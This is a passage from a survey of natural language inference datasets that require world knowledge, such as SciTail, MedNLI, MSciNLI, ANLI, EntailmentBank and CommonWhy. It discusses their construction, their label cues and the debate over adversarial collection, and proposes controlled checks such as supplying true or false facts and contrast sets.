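These scores are marks for explanations, not accuracies, so a score of 65 does not mean that a third of the answers were wrong. An explanation can lose points for leaving out a mechanism even if everything in it is correct. The highest score also went to a model closely related to the one that did the marking. The results suggest that the models often left gaps in long chains of causes, but they are not directly comparable with Yamin and colleagues' near-chance scores.

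### When ignoring knowledge is the wrong answer

Most of these tests reward a system for setting its knowledge aside, but inference that depends on knowledge requires using it. Under RTE's definition, "Rex is a labrador" entails "Rex is a dog", because a typical reader knows that labradors are dogs. Under the rules of Task 11, the same inference would be invalid, because the premises don't include that fact. Replacing the categories with letters, as Muhamad and colleagues' system does, gives "Rex is an A" and "Rex is a B", which removes the information the inference depends on.

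Replacing names can also change the correct label. McKenna and colleagues could replace India with Helsinki because their pairs depend only on the relation between the two things. But if we replace Paris with Helsinki, it no longer follows that there are Algerians in France. A model that stopped answering "entailment" would be right, but its recall would fall if the test kept the old label. Random premises and new names can still be used to check the design of a knowledge-based test if somebody works out the new labels.

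A system can therefore do very well on Task 11 and still fail on the exothermic reaction pair. A model with strong attestation bias could fail on the same pair for a different reason, since its training data may include no statement about whether this particular mixture got hot.

Training a model to follow the premise over its own knowledge also has drawbacks. When Yamin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 160 counterfactual examples, its accuracy rose to about 90% on cases where the stated link was new, but only slightly where the link contradicted known facts. They also report that such fine-tuning can make models worse at ordinary factual questions. A model trained to ignore all its stored facts would do no better on the Eiffel Tower question than one that relied on all of them, because it would no longer place the tower in Paris.

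## Building test items that need world knowledge

The standard datasets contain few pairs that need facts about the world. The GLUE diagnostic set adds some but is small, and swapping one word at a time, as in Breaking NLI, mostly tests word meaning. Other dataset builders have turned science exams and research papers into pairs, hired doctors to write them, paid people to write ones that a model gets wrong, or written out the missing knowledge step by step. Most of the first scores on these sets come from models that are long out of date.

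### Science exams and web sentences

Crowd workers who write a hypothesis to fit a label leave cues in it. Khot, Sabharwal and Clark (2018), in *SCITAIL*, tried to avoid this by using sentences that people had written for other purposes. They built their dataset, SciTail, in four steps:

1. They collected 3,234 multiple-choice science questions, some from school exams and most from a crowdsourced collection.
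2. They rewrote each question and its correct answer as a statement, which became the hypothesis.
3. A search program looked for sentences with similar words in a very large collection of web text. Each sentence it found was a possible premise.
4. Five crowd workers judged whether each sentence fully supported the answer, partly supported it or was unrelated. Khot and colleagues kept a sentence only if at least four workers agreed. Full support became "entailment" and unrelated became "neutral".

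One hypothesis is that stems carry water to other parts of a plant through a system of tubes. A retrieved sentence about water moving through thin, hollow tubes in the wood of trees entails this hypothesis. Another sentence, from the instructions for an experiment, describes cutting plant stems and inserting them into tubing under water. It shares the words "plant", "stem" and "water" with the hypothesis but does not support it.

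The finished set has 27,026 pairs, of which 10,101 are entailments. In *Bridging Knowledge Gaps in Neural Entailment via Symbolic Models*, Kang, Khot and colleagues (2018) discuss one of the pairs that requires outside knowledge, in this case that the aorta is an artery. The premise describes the aorta as a large blood vessel that moves blood away from the heart, and the hypothesis is "Aorta is the major artery carrying recently oxygenated blood away from the heart". A program that only matches "large blood vessel" with "major artery" gets the pair right, but it would also accept "major vein". Kang and colleagues do not mention that the hypothesis also requires knowing that the blood in the aorta has recently come from the lungs, where it picked up oxygen.

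Kang and colleagues made up the vein version. SciTail can't contain it, because Khot and colleagues used only correct answers, so every hypothesis is supposed to be true. This is useful because a model that answers "entailment" whenever it recognises a true statement would score only 40% on the test set, well below the 60.3% for always answering "neutral". But it also means that SciTail breaks the rule that K alone must not be enough, because someone who knows the science already accepts the hypothesis and has to judge whether the premise would have been a good reason to accept it.

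The first scores were low. A small program that measured only the overlap of words and short phrases scored 70.6%, the same as ESIM. The highest score was 77.3%, from a model that Khot and colleagues designed to use the grammatical structure of the hypothesis. Kang and colleagues then built a system that could look up facts in a database of nearly 300,000 simple statements about science. It scored 77.9% with the lookup and 75.8% without it, a difference of about 45 of the 2,126 test pairs. More pairs than that may have needed facts, since the lookup was a crude comparison of words.

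SciTail also has cues, but they are mostly in the premise. *End-Task Oriented Textual Entailment via Deep Explorations of Inter-Sentence Interactions* (Yin, Roth and Schütze, 2018) reports a score of 73.4% for a classifier given only the premise, which is higher than ESIM's score with both sentences. The paper does not determine why. Perhaps sentences that answer exam questions tend to be definitions and explanations, while unrelated ones are more often things like instructions for cutting stems.

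A bigger drawback for testing knowledge is that Khot and colleagues removed many of the pairs where a reader has to supply the most knowledge, because they wanted reasoning that is obvious to a layperson. About 43% of the questions had no single sentence that fully supported the answer. For the remaining questions, they dropped 33,792 sentences that gave only partial support or divided the workers. For example, they dropped a sentence saying that the sun and other stars are in the plasma state, because the hypothesis was that plasma makes up the sun, the stars, lightning and the northern lights. A reader who knows what lightning is made of could fill that gap.

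### Clinical notes

Another approach is to choose a field that most people know little about. Romanov and Shivade (2018), in *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain*, built MedNLI from the notes that hospital staff write about patients. Doctors read a sentence from a patient's history and wrote a statement about the patient for each label, as SNLI's crowd workers had done for captions. Crowd workers could not do this for MedNLI, because access to the notes is restricted and the labels require medical training. The dataset contains 14,049 pairs.

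In one entailment, the premise reports that a patient's ALT, AST and lactate were elevated, and the hypothesis is that the patient has abnormal LFTs. The missing knowledge is:

- "LFTs" stands for liver function tests.
- ALT and AST are liver enzymes that these tests measure.
- A level above the normal range counts as abnormal.

A doctor makes this inference instantly, but it doesn't require a theory of how the liver works. The first two items are vocabulary that anyone could look up in a medical dictionary. A pair drawn from specialist text therefore needs knowledge most people lack, but it may not need a domain theory.

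The best model in the first MedNLI experiments scored about 73.5%. The dataset's weakness is that the doctors developed much the same habits as the crowd workers. Herlihy and Rudinger (2021), in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, found that entailed hypotheses tend to be vaguer versions of the premise, and neutral ones tend to add a condition that often accompanies the one in the premise. Contradictions often assert that the patient is healthy, which is a strong cue because sentences from hospital notes usually describe something wrong.

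### Research papers

Sadat and Caragea (2022), in *SciNLI*, found a way to get specialist pairs without asking anyone to write them. Scientists often begin a sentence with a phrase that shows how it relates to the previous one. SciNLI uses these phrases as labels for 107,412 pairs of sentences from papers on computational linguistics. Sadat and Caragea (2024), in *MSciNLI*, applied the method to five more areas: hardware, networks, software engineering, security, and papers from the machine learning conference NeurIPS. There are four labels:

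| Label | How the pair arises |
|---|---|
| Contrasting | The second sentence began with "However", "In contrast" or similar |
| Reasoning | It began with "Therefore", "As a result" or similar |
| Entailment | It began with "In particular", "That is" or similar |
| Neutral | The two sentences come from different places in the same paper |

A program deletes the linking phrase, so a model has to infer the relation from the remaining text. Of MSciNLI's 132,320 pairs, 127,320 are for training and keep their automatic labels, some of which are wrong. For the other 5,000, three trained students labelled each pair without seeing the phrase, and Sadat and Caragea kept a pair only if the majority agreed with its automatic label. This happened for 88% of the pairs the students labelled.

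One entailment concerns phase-change memory (PCM), a type of computer memory. The first sentence states that very small PCM cells suffer from thermal interference between cells during programming, known as write disturbance. According to the second, the heat from writing one cell may spread and disturb the resistance of its neighbours. To connect them fully, a reader needs to know several things:

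- PCM stores data in a material whose electrical resistance depends on its physical state.
- Writing to a cell means heating it to change that state.
- Heat spreads to nearby material, and more of it reaches the neighbours when the cells are closer together.
- Enough heat can change a neighbour's state, and with it the resistance that represents the data.

This is much closer to a domain theory than the liver pair is. From the same principles, a reader could infer that better insulation between cells should reduce the problem. But a reader could also choose the right label without knowing those principles, since "thermal interference" between cells already suggests that heat is spreading from one to another.

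The labels in these sets have slightly different meanings than they do elsewhere. "In particular" and "specifically" usually introduce a more detailed statement than the one before, whereas an ordinary entailed hypothesis can't add details that the premise and background knowledge leave open. The "reasoning" label is looser still. In one such pair, the first sentence reports that uneven data traffic wastes network resources, and the second concludes that it is important to understand how the traffic is distributed. The second sentence is a sensible continuation, but the first doesn't make it true. The sets measure whether a model can follow a scientific argument, which is related to NLI but broader.

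The second sentence in MSciNLI's pairs also contains cues to the label. RoBERTa scored an F1 of 52.6 from that sentence alone, about twice the 25% accuracy of random guessing. Another limit is that all six areas involve computers. *A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference* (2025) adds a test set from three fields outside computer science, including psychology and engineering.

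### What the gap between experts and non-experts shows

MSciNLI is unusual in having scores for people with and without training in the field. Sadat and Caragea hired three of each to label a small random sample of the test set. These are the average F1 scores, with standard deviations:

| Who or what labelled the pairs | F1 |
|---|---|
| Experts | 89.3 ± 1.2 |
| Non-experts | 79.8 ± 4.4 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on MSciNLI | 77.2 ± 0.3 |
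| Llama 2 (13 billion parameters), prompted with four examples | 51.8 |

The models' scores are for the full test set. Both models are old, and Llama 2's score rose from 26 to 52 with a reworded prompt, so it is weak evidence of what language models could do even then.

The experts' lead of nearly 10 points shows that background in the field helps, but it also puts a rough limit on how often it matters. In accuracy, the experts scored 89.1% and the non-experts 79.5%. Suppose the non-experts did as well as the experts on pairs that need no special background and guessed at random, with a 25% chance of being right, on the rest. If s is the share of pairs that need the background, then

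s × (89.1 − 25) = 89.1 − 79.5,

which gives s = 0.15. If the non-experts could get half of those pairs right by eliminating unlikely labels, s would be about 0.25. On either assumption, most pairs in a test made entirely from specialist papers need no specialist background.

The share that needs a domain theory is probably even smaller, because experts have other advantages. They know the field's abbreviations and individual facts, and they are used to the style of argument in its papers. Any of these could explain part of the gap. Each group also had only three people, and the non-experts' scores varied a good deal, so one weak performer could have widened the gap.

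A better experiment would give the non-experts a glossary for half of the pairs and a short explanation of the relevant principles for the other half. The pairs mainly tested vocabulary if the glossary closed the gap, and theory if only the explanation did.

RoBERTa scored close to the non-experts, but it had trained on 127,320 pairs with the same kinds of label, while they had three practice rounds. Its score therefore does not show that it had as much knowledge as they did. Training on more scientific text seemed to help models. SciBERT, a version of BERT trained only on scientific text, scored 76.5, compared with 73.2 for BERT. But RoBERTa scored slightly higher than SciBERT without that specialised training.

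### Writing items against a live model

Instead of choosing difficult material, a builder can let people search for whatever a model finds difficult. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, did this over three rounds. The resulting dataset is called ANLI. Each round went like this:

1. A crowd worker received a passage and a label, and wrote a hypothesis to fit the label.
2. A model labelled the pair immediately, and the worker saw how probable the model considered each label.
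3. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in the later ones.
4. If the model was wrong, the worker explained why, and two other people checked the label. A third person settled any disagreement.
5. At the end of the round, Nie and colleagues trained a stronger model, partly on the new pairs, for workers to attack in the next round.

The workers earned a bonus for each checked pair that fooled the model. Only these pairs went into the development and test sets. Some workers wrote only test pairs, so a model could not do well on those pairs by learning the workers' style from the training data.

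| Round | Model under attack | Source of passages | Pairs | Attempts that fooled the model and passed the check | RoBERTa's test accuracy after all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | Wikipedia | 18,946 | 18.3% | 73.8% |
| 2 | Several versions of RoBERTa | Wikipedia | 47,460 | 8.1% | 48.9% |
| 3 | Several stronger versions of RoBERTa | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech and others | 102,859 | 8.6% | 44.4% |

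The last column gives results for a RoBERTa model trained on SNLI, MultiNLI, a fact-checking dataset and all three rounds of ANLI. The same model scored 92.6% on SNLI. Chance accuracy on ANLI is 33.3%.

One third-round passage is a news item about a goose that ran onto a rugby field during a match while the crowd chanted its name. The hypothesis is that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. The label is entailment, but the model answered "neutral". The missing piece is the everyday knowledge that people who chant a name to cheer for an animal normally believe the name belongs to it. This knowledge alone is not enough to establish the hypothesis, because nobody could know about this goose without the passage.

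Nie and colleagues had an expert tag 500 development pairs from each round. On average, 58% needed reasoning that drew on outside knowledge or additional facts, such as that Rwanda has no coast. The share rose from 53% in the first round to 63% in the third. These shares are far above the 6% that the TaxiNLI annotators found in MultiNLI, though Nie and colleagues' category is broader. Williams, Thrush and Kiela later tagged all three development sets in more detail in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020).

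The ANLI workers were never told to use world knowledge. They used whatever fooled the model, including idioms, wordplay and arithmetic with dates. Testers therefore can't tell from a low ANLI score which of these a model has trouble with unless they break the score down by tag.

ANLI did not get rid of cues either. A RoBERTa model given only the hypotheses scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8% on the three rounds. Adding the passage raised the score by less than three points in the second and third rounds. Nie and colleagues argue that the test pairs were too hard, because a model trained only on ANLI must have learned something useful to reach about 86% on MultiNLI. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why a model without the passage scored 10 to 16 points above chance.

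Those cues were new, since a hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI instead scored between 29% and 33% on ANLI. The workers formed new habits because they had to avoid the old ones. A hypothesis with a familiar cue to its own label would rarely have fooled the model they were writing against.

### Whether one model's mistakes make a fair test

The main argument for adversarial collection is that ordinary test sets become less useful as models improve. Models reached human scores on GLUE soon after its release while still making simple mistakes. When people write items to fool a model, builders can always collect another round, and the writers have a reason to be inventive.

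Adversarial pairs can also be good training data, though that does not necessarily make them a fair test. When Nie and colleagues replaced part of RoBERTa's SNLI and MultiNLI training data with the same number of ANLI pairs, its accuracy on the first-round development set rose from 45.1% to 72.6%, while its scores on SNLI and MultiNLI barely changed. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) collected adversarial pairs over 20 rounds on a small number of passages. Models trained on these pairs made 26% fewer errors on an expert-written test set than models trained on ordinary pairs.

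Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, agree that the old tests are broken but reject this solution. They argue that a test made of one model's mistakes can favor models that are "different without being better". Suppose models A and B each get 90% of ordinary pairs right and make their mistakes independently. If a builder keeps only the pairs that A gets wrong, A scores 0% on the new test and B scores about 90%, although the two models are equally good.

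They also object that such a test stops covering whatever the first model could already do. If A handles negation well, the test will contain few pairs that depend on negation, so a later model could handle negation very badly and still score almost as well. The test also leaves out facts A has learned, so it covers the facts A lacks rather than a fair sample of those a reader needs.

In *Dynabench*, a paper describing a platform for adversarial collection, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) address much the same worries as Bowman and Dahl, though not in direct reply to them. They suggest using several different models as opponents, so that no single model's quirks dominate. They also recommend testing on every earlier round and on good ordinary test sets, just as programmers keep old tests when they write new ones. They admit that nobody can allow for models that don't exist yet, but expect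 a group of good current models to be a reasonable substitute.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, trained a range of models on SNLI and MultiNLI and tested them on ANLI. In the second and third rounds, most scored at chance, and only the largest DeBERTa models did better. RoBERTa-Large, the type of model that workers had targeted when writing the pairs, scored well below chance. ANLI offered only two targeted models to compare, but Phang and colleagues also found that targeted models did especially badly in much larger experiments with automatic filtering. In those experiments, the ranking of models also changed with the model used for filtering.

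Bowman and Dahl are right that nobody should use ANLI to compare RoBERTa with its rivals. The problem is smaller for later models, since the workers did not write the pairs to target those models' mistakes. The objection about coverage is harder to answer. Using several adversary models doesn't solve it, because the pairs that all of them get right are still left out. Testing on ordinary sets as well does help, but that means accepting that an adversarial set is not enough on its own.

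Their own proposal is to start with good crowdsourced data and have experts fill the gaps and remove the cues. This would also be expensive. They estimate that 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost over $1 million. Kiela and colleagues put the cost of an ANLI pair at about $1, compared with $0.50 for a checked SNLI pair.

Bowman and Dahl also had a different goal, which was to measure language understanding. They see it as a drawback of naturally occurring text that factual knowledge can overshadow the skills they want to test. In a test of knowledge-dependent inference, that knowledge is part of what the builder wants to measure.

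### Choosing the better explanation

Readers also use background knowledge to work out what probably happened between two events. In 2019, Chandra Bhagavatula and colleagues introduced a test of this called abductive NLI. Abduction means inferring the best explanation for something. A model receives two observations and two hypotheses about what happened in between, and has to choose the more plausible hypothesis.

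In an example that Bhagavatula and colleagues use to illustrate the task, Jenny goes to work and leaves a window slightly open. When she comes home, her house is a mess. Three possible explanations are:

- A thief broke in through the window.
- A large bird flew into the house.
- At work, Jenny opened a window and the wind blew her papers around.

The best hypothesis h is the one with the highest probability given both observations, which is proportional to

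Pr(h | O1) × Pr(O2 | h, O1).

The first factor is how likely h is to happen after O1, and the second is how well h would then account for O2. The papers at work could easily have blown around, but this would not make a mess of the house, so the second factor is low. A large bird might make a mess, but large birds rarely fly into houses. Both factors are reasonably high for the thief, but to see this a reader needs to know that burglars look for open windows and search through belongings without tidying up.

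The dataset uses the first and last sentences of short everyday stories as its two observations. Crowd workers wrote plausible explanations, then changed a few words to make implausible ones. A program selected pairs of explanations that were hard for a model to tell apart. The set has about 20,000 pairs of observations and 200,000 explanations. BERT scored 68.9% at first, compared with 91.4% for people and 50% for guessing.

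In abductive NLI, the correct answer does not follow from the observations. Jenny's house might be a mess because her teenage son came home early, so a careful reader would label the thief hypothesis neutral under ordinary NLI rules. The task measures whether a model can rank explanations. A good score means that the model has learned what tends to happen in everyday life, but not that it can tell when the evidence is strong enough to draw a conclusion. Changing a few words can also make an explanation odd in itself, so a model may be able to reject it without using the observations.

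### Writing the knowledge out as a tree

The sets described so far do not record K. EntailmentBank, which Bhavana Dalvi and colleagues released in 2021, includes every step from the facts to the conclusion. They took school science questions and turned each one, with its correct answer, into a hypothesis. Trained annotators then built a tree leading from simple facts to each hypothesis. Each step in the tree combines two or more statements into a new one.

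For the hypothesis that eruptions can cause plants to die, the steps are:

1. Eruptions produce ash clouds, and ash blocks sunlight. Therefore, eruptions block sunlight.
2. Eruptions block sunlight, and producers die without sunlight. Therefore, eruptions can cause plants to die.

In biology, "producers" are organisms that make their own food. The second step also relies on the fact that plants are producers. Small pieces of knowledge like this can easily go unstated, even when someone is trying to write everything down.

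The 1,840 trees average about three steps each. A model has to build each tree from only the facts it needs, from those facts mixed with irrelevant ones, or from a large collection of facts that it must search. In the easiest version, Google's T5 built 35% of the trees perfectly. This strict measure can underestimate a model, because there may be more than one good way to arrange the same facts.

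Comparing the three conditions helps separate finding knowledge from using it, which a single label can't do. However, the trees take a lot of expert work, so the set is tiny compared with SNLI. EntailmentBank also has no premise in the usual sense. Its facts and conclusions are all general truths, so K alone always entails H. A premise about a particular volcano and a particular field would fix this. The reader would then have to decide whether the ash cloud was thick enough and lasted long enough to kill the plants, just as the exothermic reaction pair depends on where the heat went.

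### Joining facts about people and places to everyday rules

*CommonWhy* (Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner, 2026) records the missing knowledge on a larger scale. Its 15,000 questions begin with "why", and each combines facts about particular people, places or events with a general rule that most people would accept.

One question asks why Katarina Barley, a German politician, wouldn't need a visa to attend the 2024 Champions League final. A reader needs three facts: she is a German citizen, the match was in London, and Germans can make short visits to Britain without a visa. A general rule connects them:

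People don't need a visa to attend an event abroad if the host country admits citizens of their own country visa-free.

Toroghi and colleagues built the questions as follows:

1. They took rules like this from older datasets and had GPT-5.1 suggest more. Two people checked each new rule, and both had to approve it.
2. They turned each rule into a question and answer with blanks for the people, places and events.
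3. A program filled the blanks with entries from Wikidata, a large public database of facts, that fitted the rule.
4. Two people looked through the facts for other good answers and kept those that both had found. Barley, for example, is also a British citizen.

The program took its facts from the database because language models sometimes make facts up. Each question comes with the relevant facts, the rule and a list of accepted answers. Models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o judged whether the answer matched any on the list. Toroghi and colleagues also divided the questions into two halves according to how much information Wikidata has about the people and things in them:

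| Model | Less well-known half | Better-known half |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 67.9% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 57.1% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.8% | 46.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40.9% | 41.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.2% | 43.4% |

Both halves use the same rules, so the small differences in scores between them suggest that obscure facts caused few of the errors. A system that checked GPT-5.1's claims against Wikidata scored 56.2% on the less well-known half and 62.3% on the other, almost the same as GPT-5.1 alone. If missing facts were the main problem, checking the claims should have helped more.

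Toroghi and colleagues conclude that even leading models struggle with this kind of reasoning, but the scores are weaker evidence for that than they seem. There is no human score for comparison, and "why" questions often have more good answers than two people will think of. One question asks why An Chang-ok couldn't have voted for Choi Kyu-hah to become president of South Korea. The accepted answers are that An is not a South Korean citizen, that An was born in 2003, after Choi took office in 1979, and that Choi did not become president through a public election. A model that gives a different true reason gets no credit. The models in the table are also well behind the best ones of late 2026.

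CommonWhy is not an NLI dataset, because the question already states that Barley needs no visa. But the recorded facts and rules make it easy to write NLI pairs. The premise could be that a German citizen flew to London for a football match, and the hypothesis that she did not need a visa for the trip. If she is an Indian citizen instead, the hypothesis no longer follows, because Indian citizens need a visa. The two premises differ only in her nationality, so labeling both pairs correctly requires knowledge of the visa rules.

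## Checking that a test set measures knowledge-based inference

A model may get a knowledge-dependent item wrong because it lacks the fact or because it has the fact but fails to use it, and it may get the item right by using a surface cue. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these cases, but a tester often can by changing the item in a controlled way and checking whether the model's answer changes as it should.

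Take this invented item:

- P: "Dr Okafor spent all of March in Tauranga."
- H: "Dr Okafor was in New Zealand in March."

The label is entailment, and the missing fact is that Tauranga is in New Zealand.

### Six ways to change an item

| Check | Change | Right result | What a wrong result suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the premise | Give the model only H | Accuracy over the whole test near the majority-class baseline | The hypotheses contain cues, or K alone settles them |
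| Swap in an unrelated premise | "The bridge reopened after repairs." | Neutral | The model answers from H alone |
| Replace the names | "Mr Lindqvist spent all of March in Dunedin", with H changed to match | Entailment | The model relied on something it had stored about the old names, or doesn't know where Dunedin is |
| Supply the missing fact | Add "Tauranga is in New Zealand" | Entailment | The model can't apply the fact even when it has it |
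| Supply a false fact | Add "Suppose that Tauranga is in Chile" | Contradiction | The model ignores the supplied fact |
| Change one detail | Replace Tauranga with Toowoomba, which is in Australia | Contradiction | The model's answer doesn't depend on where the town is |

Removing the premise mainly tests the items, by showing whether their labels can be predicted from the hypotheses alone. SNLI fails this check badly, since a simple classifier can label about two-thirds of its pairs correctly this way. But a test set can pass and still contain cues that involve both sentences, such as word overlap.

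An unrelated premise is the easiest change for a model to handle, because it only has to detect that the subject is different. Replacing the names is a harder test, but the tester should separately ask the model where Dunedin is. Otherwise, a wrong answer on the test item might only mean that the model never learned this fact.

A supplied fact must not settle the hypothesis by itself, as "Dr Okafor visited New Zealand in March" would. If an item depends on a theory, the tester can supply the theory in parts. For the exothermic reaction pair, the parts could be the definition of "exothermic" and the principle that connects heat with temperature. If only the principle helps, the model had probably already learned the word's meaning.

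The word "suppose" makes clear that the false fact is a supposition and not a mistake. This was unclear in some of Yamin and colleagues' questions about rain and deserts.

### Supplying true facts

Several researchers have given models extra facts and measured the effect on their scores, which was usually small.

Kang and colleagues' SciTail system gained 2.1 points from looking up facts. It splits the hypothesis into short statements, finds the 100 database facts that share the most words with each one, and scores the closest match. A small network combines this score with the output of an ordinary NLI network and a measure of word overlap with the premise. Kang and colleagues chose a database that contains only very short facts, such as that hydrogen is an element, so that the facts could fill small gaps but not prove a hypothesis without the premise.

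Removing the word-overlap measure lowered the score by 3.2 points, more than removing the facts did. The lookup also did not always find a useful fact. For the hypothesis that plant cells have a cell wall and animal cells don't, the closest fact was that a cell is located in an animal, which does not support the hypothesis. A simpler version of the system still changed its answer from wrong to right on this pair. Kang and colleagues count this as a case where knowledge filled the gap, but it looks more like luck.

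Three other experiments used ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge that links words and phrases by relations such as "synonym", "antonym" and "is a". In *Dynamic Integration of Background Knowledge in Neural NLU Systems*, Weissenborn, Kočiský and Dyer (2017) built a network that reads the premise, then the hypothesis, then up to 20 ConceptNet statements that link a word in the premise to a word in the hypothesis. The network adjusts its word embeddings at each step and passes them to an ordinary NLI network, either ESIM or a simpler BiLSTM.

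Schuff, Yang and colleagues (*Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?*, 2021) used embeddings made from ConceptNet to influence which words a network compares across the two sentences. Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez (*Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference*, 2026) put ConceptNet relations directly into the prompts of small language models, and compared several ways of doing this on a two-label version of the GLUE diagnostic set.

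| Experiment | Model | Test | Accuracy without facts | Accuracy with facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Their full system | SciTail | 75.8% | 77.9% |
| Weissenborn and colleagues | BiLSTM | MultiNLI, matched | 75.3% | 76.8% |
| Weissenborn and colleagues | ESIM | MultiNLI, matched | 77.8% | 78.8% |
| Weissenborn and colleagues | ESIM | SNLI | 88.0% | 87.8% |
| Schuff and colleagues | Network based on ESIM | SNLI | 89.2% | 89.0% |
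| Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez | Llama 3.2 | GLUE diagnostic set | 60.0% | 59.8% |
| Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez | Phi-3 Medium | GLUE diagnostic set | 76.8% | 77.3% |

The last two rows are changes of about two and five pairs out of 1,104.

These results are compatible with facts being useful for inference. Most pairs in SNLI and MultiNLI need no outside fact, and a model may already know the ones it needs. Weissenborn and colleagues found that ConceptNet helped ESIM much more when they reduced its training data and the information in its word embeddings, so ESIM had probably learned many of the same relations from those sources. The supplied facts can also be wrong. One of Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez's examples includes the relation that a long-sleeved white shirt is a T-shirt.

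Average accuracy can also stay the same while accuracy rises sharply on some kinds of examples and falls sharply on others. On the stress tests, ConceptNet raised the accuracy of Schuff and colleagues' network on numerical reasoning from 32% to 40% but lowered it on antonyms from 38% to 33%. The drop on antonyms is surprising because ConceptNet lists antonyms. A likely reason is that the network received only a measure of how closely two words are related, which does not distinguish opposites from synonyms.

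Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez report gains of up to 11.6 points from a more elaborate method. They sort the relations into groups, such as opposites and more general terms, and ask the model about each pair four times, giving it a different group each time. A decision tree, which learns rules from labelled pairs, then combines the four answers into one. They argue that the tree could only have found a pattern if the relations were informative, and conclude that language models need structured knowledge.

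But the tree could also have learned to correct a model's biases, such as answering "entailment" too often. On SICK, a majority vote over the four answers did no better than the model without relations. A fairer comparison would train the same kind of tree on four answers the model gave with irrelevant relations in the prompt.

### Supplying false facts

Weissenborn and colleagues also tested their networks with false facts. They trained the networks on true ConceptNet statements, then swapped the words "synonym" and "antonym" in the statements supplied with the test items. Accuracy fell by about 10% for both the BiLSTM and ESIM on the MultiNLI items that had such a statement.

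One premise contains the phrase "the net cost of operations", and the hypothesis is "The gross cost". The network predicted "contradiction" when it was given the statement that "gross" is an antonym of "net", and "entailment" when it was given the statement that they are synonyms.

A network could do this by learning that the word "antonym" usually goes with contradictions. Another of their examples suggests that the network had learned more than that. In the premise, a man's style "seems amateurish", and in the hypothesis, he "didn't look like an amateur". If "seem" and "look like" are synonyms, the right answer is "contradiction". The network gave that answer, and it switched to "entailment" when given the information that they are antonyms. This is only one chosen example, but a rule based on the word "antonym" alone would have got it wrong.

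The 10% drop shows that the networks relied on the statements, but not that they needed them. A network that always receives a reliable statement during training gains little from using what it could have learned elsewhere. To find out whether the statements are needed, a tester would compare that network with one trained without any statements, using the same test items.

### A worked example with 1,000 invented items

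Combining two of the checks can show why a model fails. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a test has 1,000 items like the one about Dr Okafor, each needing one missing fact, with the three labels equally common. The tester runs every item four times, with and without the premise and with and without the fact. The table gives the number of right answers:

| Model | Premise, no fact | Premise and fact | No premise, no fact | Fact, no premise | Most likely explanation |
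|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 880 | 900 | 333 | 333 | It has the facts and applies them |
| B | 447 | 900 | 333 | 333 | It lacks most of the facts |
| C | 467 | 500 | 333 | 333 | It has most of the facts but rarely applies them |
| D | 700 | 700 | 700 | 700 | It uses a cue in the hypothesis |

On the ordinary test, which gives the premise but no fact, B and C are indistinguishable because their scores differ by two points and each has a margin of error of about three. The test distinguishes them only when it also supplies the fact. D scores much higher than either, but it does just as well without the premise.

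If a model works out a share u of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is u + (1 − u)/3, so

u = (3 × accuracy − 1) / 2.

For B, u is 0.17 without the fact and 0.85 with it. Dividing the first by the second suggests that B already had about 20% of the facts it needed. For C, u is 0.20 without the fact and 0.25 with it, so it had about 80% of the facts but could apply a fact only a quarter of the time. This assumes that a model applies a fact from its own memory as reliably as one in the prompt, which may not be true.

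Real models will often show a mixture. Suppose a fifth model gets 600 items right with the premise alone, 850 with the premise and the fact, and 500 without the premise. The formula suggests that it uses a cue in about 250 items. If it also uses those cues when it has the premise, it gets 350 of the other 750 items right without the fact and 600 with it. On those 750 items, it then has about 29% of the facts and applies a fact 70% of the time. But it may not use the cues when it has the premise, as Srikanth and Rudinger found for many of the SNLI items they edited.

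The condition with the fact but no premise checks whether a model can choose the right label just by comparing the supplied fact with the hypothesis. For example, the hypothesis mentions New Zealand in both the entailment and the matching contradiction, but the entailment supplies the fact that Tauranga is in New Zealand, while the contradiction supplies the fact that Toowoomba is in Australia. A model can then label both items correctly without knowing where Dr Okafor went. Supplying both facts with both items fixes this.

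### Pairs that differ in one detail

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) recommends that every new test include contrast sets. A contrast set is a test item together with one or more slightly changed versions of it, which usually have a different label. A model is consistent on a set if it gets every version right, including the original. The changes should be small enough to keep any surface cues in place, so that a model relying on those cues gives the same answer to every version.

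"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" presents contrast sets for ten datasets. None is a standard NLI dataset, but some depend heavily on background knowledge. In one item from MC-TACO, a test of common sense about time, Tom is "now a dissolute alcoholic", and the question is how often he drinks. "Every other night" is a likely answer. In the changed version, Tom keeps very healthy habits, and the same answer becomes unlikely.

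Here are five of the ten results. The models were among the best of their time, and the scoring method varies between datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Model, original items | Model, changed items | Model, consistency | People, original items | People, changed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 | Not tested | Not tested |
| ROPES | Applying a passage's principles to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 | 73.0 |
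| Quoref | Tracking who is who in a passage | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Whether a statement supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| IMDb | Whether a film review is positive | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

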